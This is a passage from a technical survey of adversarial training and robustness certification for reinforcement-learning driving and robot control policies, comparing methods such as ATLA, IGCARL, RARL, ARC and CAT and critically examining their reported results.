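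Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning has no labels giving the right action when the adversary alters an observation. The policy must learn this from later rewards, which also depend on everything else that happened in the episode. An untrained policy is also fragile. A robot that falls within a few steps whenever the adversary interferes never gathers the experience it needs to learn to walk.

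The adversary in the PPO experiments also chose perturbations that did little damage. PPO estimates how good a situation is, $V(s)$, but not how good each action is in that situation, so the adversary looked for the false observation that made the situation look worst, the one with the lowest $V(\hat{s})$. In the left turn, that might be a car dangerously close to the bumper. The policy would respond by braking, which is usually harmless. Against the ordinary Walker policy, this attack removed only about 30 of 4,620 points, while the robust Sarsa attack removed about 3,700. Adversarial training therefore made learning much harder but barely exposed the policy to the perturbations that could hurt it.

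Later results suggest that the collapse was not inevitable. Wang trained PPO policies on three Atari games with the adversary active at every step. This adversary pushes the policy towards the actions it is least likely to take. In a well-trained policy with some randomness left, those are also the actions with the lowest value, so the adversary needs no separate value estimate. In Space Invaders, ordinary PPO scored 2,836 without an attack and 63 under the strongest attack, while Wang's policy scored 2,719 without an attack and 2,558 under the strongest. But all of the deliberate attacks in the test were gradient methods from the same family as the training adversary, and none planned ahead.

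### An adversary that learns alongside the policy

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, replaced the gradient calculation with an adversary trained by reinforcement learning. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains the policy against the SA-RL attacker described earlier. The attacker's reward is the negative of the policy's, and it needs no gradients from the policy. Training alternates one PPO update of the policy with one PPO update of the attacker.

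The policy has to learn from the false observations it received. When the researchers used the true observations in its training records instead, the results were worse.

The paper distinguishes two sources of weakness. A neural network may react erratically to tiny changes in its input, but a policy can also be weak without a neural network, as a small grid world shows. The player has to reach a target while avoiding traps, and the adversary may report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. The policy that is best without an adversary then repeatedly walks into a trap. A policy with memory gets close to the perfect score, and a controller with just eight internal states is enough to achieve this.

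Memory can help because successive readings constrain each other. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained ATLA policies with an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier steps.

The table gives average episode rewards, first without an attack and then under the strongest of six types of attack. For each method, the researchers trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness. The method in the last column adds a penalty on changes in the policy's output.

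| Robot (entries in observation) | PPO | PPO trained against the value-based adversary | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (11) | 3,167 / 636 | 2,755 / 291 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker (17) | 4,472 / 1,086 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah (17) | 7,117 / −660 | 5,241 / 447 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |
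| Ant (111) | 5,687 / −872 | 3,469 / −672 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

The second column shows scores from a new attempt at the older kind of adversarial training. This time the policies learned to walk, which suggests that the 2020 collapse was partly due to settings or implementation. But on Hopper and Walker they were still less robust than ordinary PPO.

Memory alone gave little protection. An LSTM policy trained without an adversary scored −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah under attack. LSTM policies trained with the learned adversary outperformed plain ATLA on all four robots.

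ATLA was weakest on Ant, which has by far the longest observation. The adversary has to choose 111 changes at once, and it probably never became strong enough to train the policy well. A driving policy's observation of 26 numbers is closer in length to Walker's 17, so this problem is less of a concern for lists of numbers than for camera images. The driving methods described below avoid it because their learned adversaries choose only a target acceleration, and a gradient search then finds the perturbation, as in PA-AD.

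### What the adversary is rewarded for

In ATLA the policy's loss is the adversary's gain, which makes training a *zero-sum game*. This suits a walking robot, because falling over lowers its reward. In the left turn, however, an adversary that minimises return would tend to stop the car rather than crash it, so the policy would mostly learn to avoid being slowed down. This could even make the policy more dangerous, because it may learn to discount reports of nearby traffic if most of those it receives during training are false. Wei and colleagues class an earlier method, *Robust Lane Change Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, as zero-sum.

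In a *general-sum game*, the two sides have separate rewards. The adversary receives 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, while the policy is still rewarded for both speed and safety. The adversary therefore gains nothing by merely delaying the vehicle.

Rewarding the adversary for collisions rather than for lowering the policy's return has two drawbacks. First, the return during training no longer estimates the worst case, and the policy does not practise against an attacker who only wants to block a junction. Second, as the policy improves and collisions become rare, the adversary has little left to learn from and may stop improving before training ends.

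### How far ahead the adversary plans

In *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*, He, Huang and Lv (2024) proposed the method, usually abbreviated DARRL, that both left-turn studies use as their main comparison. According to Fan and colleagues, its adversary searches for the perturbation most likely to cause a collision. It combines FGSM with Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model fitted to the trials so far to choose the next one. The policy maximises its return subject to a constraint.

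DARRL's adversary therefore already aims to cause collisions. Fan and colleagues consider it limited because it optimises each perturbation for a single time step. A policy trained only against such perturbations has no training against attacks that set up a collision several steps ahead.

A compromise is to perturb one step at a time but choose each perturbation to increase an estimate of later danger. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Cooperative Self-Driving Vehicles* (Wang, Wang and Aouf, 2025) does something close to this for several camera-equipped cars at a CARLA intersection. Its adversary applies FGSM in the direction that raises the predicted collision risk. A separate network is trained to estimate long-term risk the way a value network estimates long-term reward. How far ahead such an adversary plans depends on how good the estimate is.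 The cars also share their observations, so an attack on one car's camera can mislead the others.

### IGCARL: a planning adversary and two constraints

Fan and colleagues let the adversary learn whole sequences. Their method, intelligent general-sum constrained adversarial reinforcement learning (IGCARL), trains the adversary with SAC. It observes the true 26 numbers and names a target acceleration, which BIM then tries to bring about. The adversary may do this at every step, and it receives a reward only for a collision. (Anyone rebuilding the method should check the sign of the BIM update. As printed, it moves the policy's output away from the target, and Wei and colleagues give the same update with the opposite sign.)

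Training against such an adversary can ruin a policy's ordinary driving, so Fan and colleagues add two constraints. In short notation, with $o$ the true observation and $o'$ the false one, they are

$$C_1=\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{adv}(o,\pi(o))\big]\le 0.01,\qquad C_2=\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \pi(o)-\pi(o')\rVert^2\big]\le 0.01.$$

$C_1$ is the *collision-risk constraint*. To learn, the adversary has to estimate how likely a collision is after the car executes a given acceleration. Fan and colleagues reuse this estimate, $Q^{adv}$, to measure the policy's risk, and require it to be low for the acceleration that the policy would choose on the true observation. $Q^{adv}$ is roughly a discounted probability of a crash, though it also includes SAC's bonus for randomness. It is pessimistic for an undisturbed road because it accounts for continued interference by the adversary.

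$C_2$ is the *policy-consistency constraint*, which keeps the action the policy chooses from the false observation close to the one it would choose from the true observation. If the software scales actions to between −1 and 1, a mean squared difference of 0.01 corresponds to a typical shift in the action of 0.1, or 0.76 m/s².

Both constraints are needed. A policy that accelerates regardless of what it observes satisfies $C_2$ perfectly but is unsafe, while one that drives safely on true observations may satisfy $C_1$ and still drive unsafely on false ones. Together, the constraints require a safe action on the true observation and a similar action on the false one.

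To enforce the constraints, the method uses *Lagrange multipliers*, which act as adjustable prices. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]-\lambda_1(C_1-0.01)-\lambda_2(C_2-0.01),$$

and after each update the program adjusts the prices:

$$\lambda_k\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+5\times10^{-5}\,(C_k-0.01)\big).$$

The penalty weight on a constraint rises while the policy violates it, which gives the policy more to gain from complying. The weight falls again once the policy complies by a margin, so the designer does not have to guess a fixed value.

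The Lagrange multipliers change slowly, however. Training lasts 3,000 episodes of at most 30 steps. If the program updates the multipliers once per step, starting from zero, and $C_2$ stays 0.1 above its limit throughout, $\lambda_2$ ends at no more than 0.45. A trained policy may therefore still violate the constraints, and a tester should measure both quantities instead of assuming that training has enforced the constraints.

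Under Fan and colleagues' own attack at ε = 0.05, the policy completed 87 per cent of left turns, compared with 68 per cent for DARRL. They illustrate each constraint with a single driving scene but give no collision rates with a constraint removed, so readers cannot tell from the paper how much of the gain comes from the planning adversary and how much from the constraints.

### Attacking only the critical moments

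An adversary that perturbs every step leaves the policy with no normal driving to learn from. Wei and colleagues therefore limit their adversary to five attacked steps per episode. Their criticality-aware training otherwise follows the same general-sum pattern and alternates between training the adversary and training the policy.

The adversary learns by PPO. Like the attacker in *Less is More*, it decides at each step whether to attack and which acceleration to aim for. On a step without an attack, the second decision has no effect on anything. Ordinary PPO would still reinforce or discourage it according to how the episode ended, which amounts to learning from noise. Wei and colleagues give each decision its own output and objective, and count the second only at attacked steps:

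$$J=J^{x}+x_t\,J^{u},$$

where $x_t$ marks the attacked steps as before, $J^x$ is the objective for the decision to attack and $J^u$ the objective for the target acceleration.

The attack budget leaves the policy with few attacked samples to learn from. The policy learns by SAC, which draws batches of 64 samples from a store of past steps, the *replay buffer*. If every episode ran for 30 steps and contained five attacks, a random batch would hold about 11 attacked samples. Wei and colleagues keep attacked and clean steps in separate buffers and draw half of each batch from each buffer, which raises the number to 32. The policy then trains on each attacked step about five times as often as on each clean one, though the collection of attacked steps is still fairly small.

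The third component is a consistency constraint, again with a Lagrange multiplier:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde{s})\big)\,\big|\,x_t=1\big]\le 0.1.$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If both distributions of the policy's accelerations are bell curves with the same spread, a divergence of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations between their means. The divergence is averaged over attacked steps only, because clean steps contribute zero. If half of the batch were clean, a limit of 0.1 on the whole batch would allow an average of 0.2 on the attacked half.

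The next table gives collision rates from Wei and colleagues' left-turn tests. SAC-Lag is SAC trained with an explicit safety constraint but without an adversary.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82.2% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| SAC | 10.8% | 56.7% | 87.0% | 90.8% |
| TD3 | 12.7% | 57.7% | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| SAC-Lag | 3.7% | 31.8% | 50.5% | 61.3% |
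| FNI-RL | 0% | 56.3% | 76.7% | 87.3% |
| DARRL | 18.3% | 51.8% | 57.8% | 65.2% |
| Criticality-aware training | 0% | 3.67% | 4.4% | 38.7% |

At ε = 0.03 the policy crashed in 3.67 per cent of attacked turns, while the best of the others crashed in almost a third. The policy was also slower, averaging 11.0 m/s on clean observations against 13.0 m/s for PPO. In the paper's introduction, the 3.67 per cent appears alongside "a 46.1% reduction", but that figure matches the gap in percentage points at ε = 0.05. At ε = 0.03 the gap to SAC-Lag is 28.2 points.

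The method kept its advantage in lighter and heavier traffic. Wei and colleagues trained and tested it at an arrival probability of 0.5 vehicles per second, then tested it at 0.3 and 0.7. In the lighter traffic, its success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points above the best competitor's. In the heavier traffic, its success rate was close to 100 per cent at ε = 0.03 and still above 50 per cent at ε = 0.07.

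The exact numbers may be unreliable. The paper describes five training runs with 500 test episodes each, and an average over 2,500 episodes has to be a multiple of 0.04 per cent. The reported 3.67 per cent is not, so it probably comes from fewer runs. At ε = 0.07, SAC-Lag has a success rate of 38.67 per cent and a collision rate of 61.33 per cent, while criticality-aware training has the same two values swapped, with identical standard deviations. This may be a coincidence or a copying error.

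Part of the gap in the table may also reflect how well the researchers reproduced DARRL. In their tests, its policy crashed in 18 per cent of turns without any attack and did worse under attack than SAC-Lag, which was trained without an adversary. In Fan and colleagues' tests, it crashed in 1.5 per cent of unattacked turns and did far better than SAC-Lag at ε = 0.05. The comparison does not include IGCARL.

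Wei and colleagues also do not say whether they trained a new attacker against the finished policy. If they tested it against the adversary from training, the policy had already been trained to resist that attacker, and 3.67 per cent is a best case.

Wei and colleagues ran one controlled comparison of attack timing, training a variant of their method whose adversary could attack at every step. This variant did worse both without an attack and under the sparse attack. They describe its driving as too aggressive and attribute this to the lack of clean samples.

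When the attacker in the test could also perturb every step, criticality-aware training had a collision rate 26.83 points below the variant's and a success rate 6.5 points lower. The share of its episodes that ended with the car neither across the junction nor in a crash must therefore have been about 33 points higher. Under constant attack, the policy apparently often failed to finish the turn within 30 steps. Most people would prefer that to a collision, but it would still serve an attacker who wants to block the junction. The lower collision rate therefore does not show that the policy could still drive normally under constant attack.

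### How training goes wrong, and how the curves show it

Neither left-turn study publishes training curves, but Wang publishes them for the Atari games and warns about how to read them. A training curve shows the return of whichever policy is acting in the simulator. In Wang's method, that policy acts on perturbed frames. In one competing method, it acts on clean frames, and perturbed frames are used only as training data. In the game Carnival, the competing method's curve reached about 4,500, but its finished policy scored 3,781 without an attack and about 3,570 under the strongest attack. Wang's policy scored 4,586 and 4,506, respectively.

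A single curve can therefore leave out most of the important information. It is better to plot at least three, updated at regular intervals: the clean return, the return against the current adversary, and the return against a new adversary trained from scratch on a frozen copy of the policy. For driving, each return should be plotted with its collision rate. Most of the signs below are inferred from how the algorithms work and have not yet been confirmed in published driving curves.

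*Overfitting to one adversary* appears as a gap between the second and third of these curves. The policy has learned to resist the attacks it was trained against, and a new adversary quickly finds others that work. In alternating training, the return against the current adversary should drop whenever the adversary updates and recover when the policy does. If the drops shrink over time, the policy is becoming less vulnerable, but if they stay the same size, training may be cycling, with the policy losing an old defence each time it learns a new one.

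With *drift on clean observations*, the return under attack rises while the clean return falls, because the policy has adapted to readings that are usually false and misjudges true ones. A plot of the return under attack alone makes this drift look like progress. Fan and colleagues introduced the collision-risk constraint to prevent the drift.

In Wang's experiments, instability appeared as a slow start rather than as large swings or wide differences between training runs. Wang's method varied least between runs of all those tested, but it learned much more slowly than ordinary PPO, especially early on. To find out why, Wang ran the attack on each of 50,000 game states from 50 random starting points. Halfway through training, different starting points often pushed the policy into very different behaviour, but by the end they rarely did.

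PPO relies on the policy changing only a little between updates. If the policy's behaviour under attack depends strongly on the attack's starting point, that behaviour can change a lot even when the weights stay the same. Slow early progress is therefore no reason to abandon a run, as long as the differences in behaviour between starting points are shrinking.

Training on *too few attacked samples* is the hardest problem to notice, because most averages look healthy. The clean return and the accuracy of the value estimates are both high, since clean steps dominate both. Only the collision rate under attack fails to improve. Logging the value network's error separately for attacked and clean steps shows the problem, and is easy with two buffers. If the error on attacked steps stays high, training should include more of those steps. If it falls close to zero while a new adversary still causes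 crashes, the policy has probably memorised a small set of examples, and drawing the same ones more often will not help.

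## Adversarial training against disturbances and hostile traffic

In driving, adversarial training also has a second meaning. The policy receives true observations, and the adversary interferes with the vehicle or the traffic instead. It may push the car, alter its commands or drive another vehicle. If it alters the commands, the policy chooses an action from the true state $s$ and the car executes

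$$a' = \pi(s) + d, \qquad |d_i| \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ is the *disturbance*. The policy has one advantage here that it lacks when its readings are false. If the adversary adds some steering to the left, the next observation shows the car drifting left, and the policy can correct it.

### From pushed robots to a disturbed car

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies that still work when the real machine differs from the simulator. They treated such differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force on a robot's feet against the direction of motion. Nobody can list every possible difference in advance, so they trained a second network to apply the most damaging forces.

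The method, usually abbreviated RARL, sets the policy and the adversary against each other in a zero-sum game and trains them in turns, as in ATLA. The limit on the adversary's force determines how pessimistic the training is. If the limit is zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning, and if it is too high, the adversary can always prevent the robot from doing its task.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated machines, none of them a car. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy for the two-legged Walker scored 5,854, against 5,418 for ordinary training. HalfCheetah also improved, while the other three scores hardly changed. The RARL policies kept more of their reward than ordinarily trained ones when they faced newly trained adversaries, and when the researchers changed the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. The adversary had never changed mass or friction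 directly during training, so the robustness extended somewhat beyond the forces used there.

Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, applied adversarial training to a simulated car. The car starts in the middle of a straight three-lane road at 10 m/s and has ten seconds to reach and hold a randomly assigned lane. The adversary can change the acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s² and the steering by up to 4 degrees, which is 20 per cent of the policy's maximum for each. There are no other vehicles, so a "collision" means leaving the road.

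The original RARL worked poorly here. The zero-sum adversary almost always pushed as hard as it could, since that did the most damage. Some policies became too cautious, some never recovered from early failures, and some adapted to constant maximum pushes and coped badly with anything else. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which RARL's adversary learns faster than the policy and makes training unstable.

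Ma and colleagues made two changes. First, they gave the adversary a bonus whenever its disturbance stayed below the maximum. Early in training, almost any push makes the policy fail, so the adversary scores best by pushing gently. Pushing harder raises its score only once the policy can withstand gentle pushes. Second, they used *fictitious self-play*, in which each side trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour instead of the latest version. This makes it harder for either side to win by exploiting a temporary weakness.

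Only the policy trained with both changes was clearly better than the ordinarily trained one. To test this, the researchers froze each policy and trained a new attacker against it. The ordinary policy had no failures at first, but its performance worsened quickly as the attacker learned, while the policy trained with both changes never left the road. Under random disturbances, even those with many large values, the ordinary policy was almost as safe.

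The researchers also tested the policies on cars with slower steering or a different distance between the axles. Most of the adversarially trained policies were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one. The policy with both changes was safer but received slightly less reward. The slower steering imitated that of a real test vehicle, but the researchers did not run the policies on that vehicle.

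### A hostile car in front

In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (2020), Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden used an adversary only to test a policy that follows a lead car on a motorway and tries to stay two seconds behind it. The adversary drives the lead car. Its reward at each step is 1 divided by the follower's headway in seconds, capped at 100, so it learns to make the follower come as close as possible.

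The researchers attacked two car-following policies, one trained by reinforcement learning and one trained to imitate an expert driver. Neither had crashed in ten hours of conventional simulated tests, and the imitation policy had looked safer because its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, compared with 1.11 seconds for the other. Against the learning attacker, the imitation policy crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 episodes and the reinforcement-learning policy 16 times. The imitation policy kept accelerating whenever the gap exceeded two seconds, even if the car ahead was braking. The attacker exploited this by opening a gap, waiting for the follower to speed up and then braking hard.

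A year later the same researchers used such attackers for training in *ARC* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2021). They started from the imitation policy, so their results concern a policy that had not learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The adversary does learn that way, but the policy has no reward of its own. Instead, the training program adjusts the policy's weights to increase the adversary's training loss. It can calculate how the weights affect that loss because the adversary receives the policy's pedal command as an input.

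Two additions counter overfitting. The policy trains against several adversaries at once, each in its own copy of the simulator, where it can develop its own strategy. A *distillation loss* penalises the policy for departing from the original imitation policy's behaviour in the same situation.

For each finished policy, the researchers trained five new attackers for 2,500 episodes each. The last column of the table gives the average number of crashes per attacker.

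| Training | Average headway, ordinary driving | Crashes, ordinary driving | Crashes against new attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original imitation policy | 1.99 s | 0 | 800 |
| One fixed adversary, no distillation loss | 21.08 s | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed adversary | 3.30 s | 55 | 2,490 |
| 1 learning adversary | 2.02 s | 0 | 1,150 |
| 5 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 456 |
| 10 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 224 |
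| 25 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 78 |
| 50 learning adversaries | 1.99 s | 0 | 320 |

With 25 adversaries, the share of episodes that ended in a crash fell from 32 to about 3 per cent. Training against a single adversary made the policy more vulnerable to new attackers than it had been before adversarial training. A policy trained against a fixed adversary did worse still, crashing in almost every episode. The policy in the second row never crashed, but only because it drove an average of 585 metres behind the car in front.

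The result for 50 adversaries probably reflects too little training, since they shared 2,500 episodes, or about 50 each. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) also found, in tasks other than driving, that policies trained against a group of adversaries withstood a learned attacker better than those trained against one. It was important to update only the most damaging adversaries, because updating all of them produced policies that performed badly even against the group they had trained with.

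The attackers in the ARC test were new, but they had the same reward, speed limits and position on the road as the training adversaries. The crash counts also include the episodes in which each attacker was still learning. Against the best policy, the first crash came after an average of 1,146 episodes, so a tester who stopped at 1,000 might well have seen no crashes.

### Finding failures and retraining on them

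Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving*, tried a simpler procedure with camera images. They trained two cars to cross a T-junction in CARLA and froze their policies. They then trained a third car as an adversary and retrained the first two with that adversary present.

They compared two adversaries. One earned most of its reward from collisions. The other earned nothing for collisions and a little for leaving its lane or the road, so it behaved like an erratic driver. The table gives the average rate of collisions with other cars within an episode, from 0 to 1, not the share of episodes that end in a crash.

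| Adversary | First car, before → after retraining | Second car, before → after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-seeking | 0.19 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.39 |
| Off-road | 0.55 → 0.08 | 0.40 → 0.07 |

Both cars had a rate of zero when no adversary was present. Retraining against the erratic driver helped a great deal, but retraining against the collision-seeking one made collisions more frequent. Sharif and Marijan explain that the cars could rarely recover from a deliberate collision and so learned little about avoiding one.

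However, each retrained policy was tested only against the adversary it had just trained against. The experiments also did not include cars given the same amount of extra training without an adversary, so some of the improvement may have come simply from more practice at the junction. The original policies still made frequent steering errors on their own, and after retraining against the erratic driver, both cars left their lanes less often with the adversary present than they originally had without it.

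### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The collision-seeking car at the T-junction illustrates a general problem with unrestricted adversaries, which can ram the policy's car from behind or the side. If the car crashes whatever the policy does, every action has about the same return, so the policy learns nothing. If the car can avoid the crash only by never entering the junction, the policy becomes overcautious and learns to stay out.

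The simplest remedy is to limit the adversary's movements. In both of their studies, Kuutti and colleagues put the adversary in front of the policy's car, which, as the follower, is normally responsible for keeping its distance. They also limited the adversary's acceleration to between −6 and 2 m/s² and, during training, its speed to between 12 and 30 m/s.

The lead car's minimum speed can determine whether the follower is able to avoid a crash. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, 60 metres apart, and the lead car brakes at 6 m/s². On a slippery road with a friction coefficient of 0.4, the follower can brake at only about 3.9 m/s². If the lead car may not go below 12 m/s, a follower that reacts one second late loses about 32 metres of the gap and does not crash. If the lead car may stop completely, it needs 75 metres and the follower needs about 145, so the 60-metre gap is too short to prevent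 a crash.

Limits on the adversary's speed and acceleration work for two cars on a straight road. At a busy junction, an adversary can obey these limits and still make a collision unavoidable. More complex traffic therefore requires a different kind of restriction.

### Hostile versions of recorded traffic

Closed-loop adversarial training, or CAT, takes its restriction from data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, imported 500 nine-second scenes of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset into the simulator MetaDrive. In each scene, one other vehicle becomes the adversary. A network that has learned to predict ordinary traffic proposes 32 paths for it, with a probability for each. CAT compares these with the five most recent paths that the policy's car took in the same scene and scores each candidate path $Y$ by

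$$P(Y)\sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j\, c_j,$$

where $P(Y)$ is the predicted probability of the path and $P_j$ is the probability of the policy's $j$-th recorded path. The factor $c_j$ is zero if the two paths do not collide, and otherwise $0.99^{k}$, where $k$ is the time step of the first contact. The adversary follows the path with the highest score. A path that crosses the pavement to hit the car would score poorly because ordinary drivers almost never take one.

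"Closed-loop" refers to those recent paths, which change as the policy changes, so the adversary aims at where the car is now likely to be. The open-loop version prepares all attacks before training, aimed at where the car drove in the original recording. The closed loop is practical because CAT needs only about three seconds per scene, while an earlier method with a similar success rate needs two and a half minutes.

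Zhang and colleagues trained TD3 policies on 400 scenes and tested them on the other 100, first with the recorded traffic and then with a CAT attack generated for each policy.

| Training | Crash rate, recorded traffic | Crash rate, CAT attack | Route completed, recorded traffic | Route completed, CAT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% | 63.5% |
| Hand-written attack rules | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% | 56.7% |
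| Open-loop attacks | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% | 63.5% |
| CAT | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

CAT reduced crashes both in ordinary traffic and under attack, and the cars still completed about as much of their routes. But all of these policies drove poorly, and even the best crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes. Some of these crashes may have happened because recorded vehicles follow their original paths even when the policy's car is in the way.

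The CAT policy was tested in new scenes but against the same kind of attack it had trained on. The policy trained against hand-written rules had never encountered a CAT attack, so its result is closer to a test against an unseen adversary. Its crash rate was 30.3 per cent, about two points above CAT's, and the difference was smaller than that rate's standard deviation over training runs. Much of the protection therefore carried over from one kind of hostile traffic to another. But this policy also completed about ten percentage points less of its route in ordinary traffic, so some of its apparent safety probably came from overly cautious driving.

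The adversary in CAT is also weaker than the hostile lead car in one respect. It follows a path set before the episode begins, so it cannot adjust if the policy's car brakes early.

More recent work keeps the same basic design but changes how it generates attacks. *Adv-BMT* (2025) tests its policies on 100 recorded Waymo scenes and on collision versions of those scenes made by its own generator, so it too doesn't show how the policies would handle attacks from other generators. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) illustrates its method with a left turn, a sudden brake and a cut-in. A policy without the training crashed in all three. In another scene, the adversary cuts across the policy's car, which swerves safely but makes no further progress. The adversary lowers the reward without causing a crash, as it also does in the left turn when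 it keeps the car waiting.

### Checking that a way out exists

A path that looks normal for the adversary can still be impossible for the other car to escape. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, therefore add a *solvability constraint*. The generator should make a scene $\phi'$ as hard as possible for the current policy, provided that

$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \phi') \ge \delta,$$

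where $J$ is the return and $\delta$ is a minimum level that counts as safe. At least one possible policy must be able to handle the scene.

Nobody can try every possible policy, so the researchers run a rule-based expert driver with privileged information through the generated scenes. They then fine-tune the generator to prefer paths the expert can handle. This reduced the number of unsolvable scenes from 606 to 20 and raised the solvable share from 96.05 to 99.87 per cent. The scenes remained about as dangerous, with the average minimum time to collision staying near 0.58 seconds.

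The figure of 4 per cent of scenes unsolvable to begin with probably understates how often an adversary would make a crash unavoidable. The totals match 480 scenes with 32 candidate paths each, which suggests that the researchers counted every candidate. An adversary that selects the most dangerous candidate would probably choose the unsolvable ones much more often. The expert's results are also an imperfect test of whether a scene can be solved, because the expert may fail where a better driver could succeed, or succeed thanks to information that the policy does not have.

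Mei and colleagues use a separate network to predict the policy's probability of success, $\hat{p}$, in each scene, and select training scenes in proportion to $1-\hat{p}$. This makes the constraint even more important, because without it unsolvable scenes would get the greatest weight. The complete method needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the methods it was compared with, and Mei and colleagues report fewer crashes and more completed routes in both ordinary and hostile traffic.

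### Hostile traffic and false readings

It is unclear whether training against hostile traffic also protects a policy against false observations, or the reverse. Fan and colleagues and Wei and colleagues tested their left-turn policies against false observations, while Mei and colleagues tested theirs in hostile traffic. No known driving experiment from 2025 or 2026 tests a policy trained against one of these threats on the other, though such an experiment may exist.

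This training should help somewhat, because a policy that has learned to leave room for sudden braking also has room for a wrong distance reading. At 30 m/s, a two-second headway is 60 metres, so a 10-metre error still leaves a gap of 50 metres.

But the two kinds of training also conflict. In hostile traffic, the observations are true, and a small change in a neighbouring car's position may be the first sign that it is cutting in, so the policy should respond quickly and strongly. Both left-turn methods penalise this sensitivity, because a small change may be false under their threat model. A policy trained against false readings might therefore brake too late for a real cut-in, and one trained against hostile drivers might be easier to mislead with a false one.

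It would not be difficult to test whether training against one threat protects against the other. Researchers could train three policies on the same task in the same simulator, one against disturbances, one against hostile traffic and one without an adversary, then test all three against new attackers of both kinds. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a low collision rate against one threat is not evidence of protection against the other.

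## Training for stable outputs and proving bounds on them

Adversarial training prepares a policy for the perturbations its adversary happens to find. The two left-turn methods also penalise inconsistent actions, but only at the false observation the adversary chose. A stricter kind of robust training penalises the largest change in output that any perturbation within the budget could cause. After training, an upper bound on that change can also prove that no perturbation within the budget will alter a particular decision. Researchers have developed these methods almost entirely on Atari games and simulated robots, so evidence from driving is scarce.

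### The largest change within the budget

Zhang and colleagues introduced the *state-adversarial regulariser* in 2020, together with the state-adversarial decision process. It follows from their result that a policy loses little return if false observations barely change its action probabilities. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is easier to compute than the total variation distance and limits it from above. A PPO policy usually draws its action from a bell curve with mean $\mu(s)$ and a spread σ that does not depend on the state. For a single acceleration, the penalty is then

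$$\mathcal{R}_{PPO}=\sum_s \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \frac{\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where the sum runs over the states visited in training. If σ is 0.2, a shift of 0.1 in the mean (0.76 m/s² in the left turn) costs 0.125, and doubling the shift quadruples the cost. Training minimises the ordinary PPO loss plus this penalty times a weight. The budget grows from zero to its full size over the first three quarters of training, so the policy can learn the basic task first.

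DQN needs a different penalty, since its behaviour changes only when another action overtakes the preferred one. If $a^*$ is the preferred action on the true observation, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}_{DQN}=\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

The expression in square brackets is another action's lead over $a^*$. Once $a^*$ leads by at least the small constant $c$ for every perturbation in the budget, training cannot reduce the penalty further. In the braking example, braking's lead was $M = 0.7-4d-3v$, or 0.1 at the true observation. A budget of 0.02 can push it down to −0.04, so the penalty is 0.04. Training can remove the penalty by increasing the lead or by making $M$ less sensitive to the two readings.

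Finding the inner maximum exactly is impractical for a neural network, so Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations. The first searches by gradient steps, with random noise added for PPO as in the maximal action difference attack, but it may miss the worst perturbation and so underestimate the maximum. The second, a *convex relaxation*, replaces each nonlinear unit in the network with simpler limits that are certain to contain it, which gives an upper bound on the maximum. Only the relaxation provides a guarantee, because lowering an upper bound also limits the true maximum.

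### Intervals pushed through the layers

The cheapest upper limit comes from *interval bound propagation*, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and every input lies within $r_i$ of $x_i$, each output lies within

$$\sum_i |W_{ji}|\,r_i$$

of its unperturbed value. A ReLU, the common unit that replaces negative values with zero, is applied to both ends of the interval. The calculation then moves on to the next layer and ends with an interval for each output.

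The braking formula is a single layer, and its interval is $0.1\pm7\varepsilon$. This certifies the decision to brake for any ε below about 0.014, which is 2.9 metres of gap if the software divides distance by 200 metres. FGSM flips the decision at the same point, so here the proof covers every ε at which no attack can succeed.

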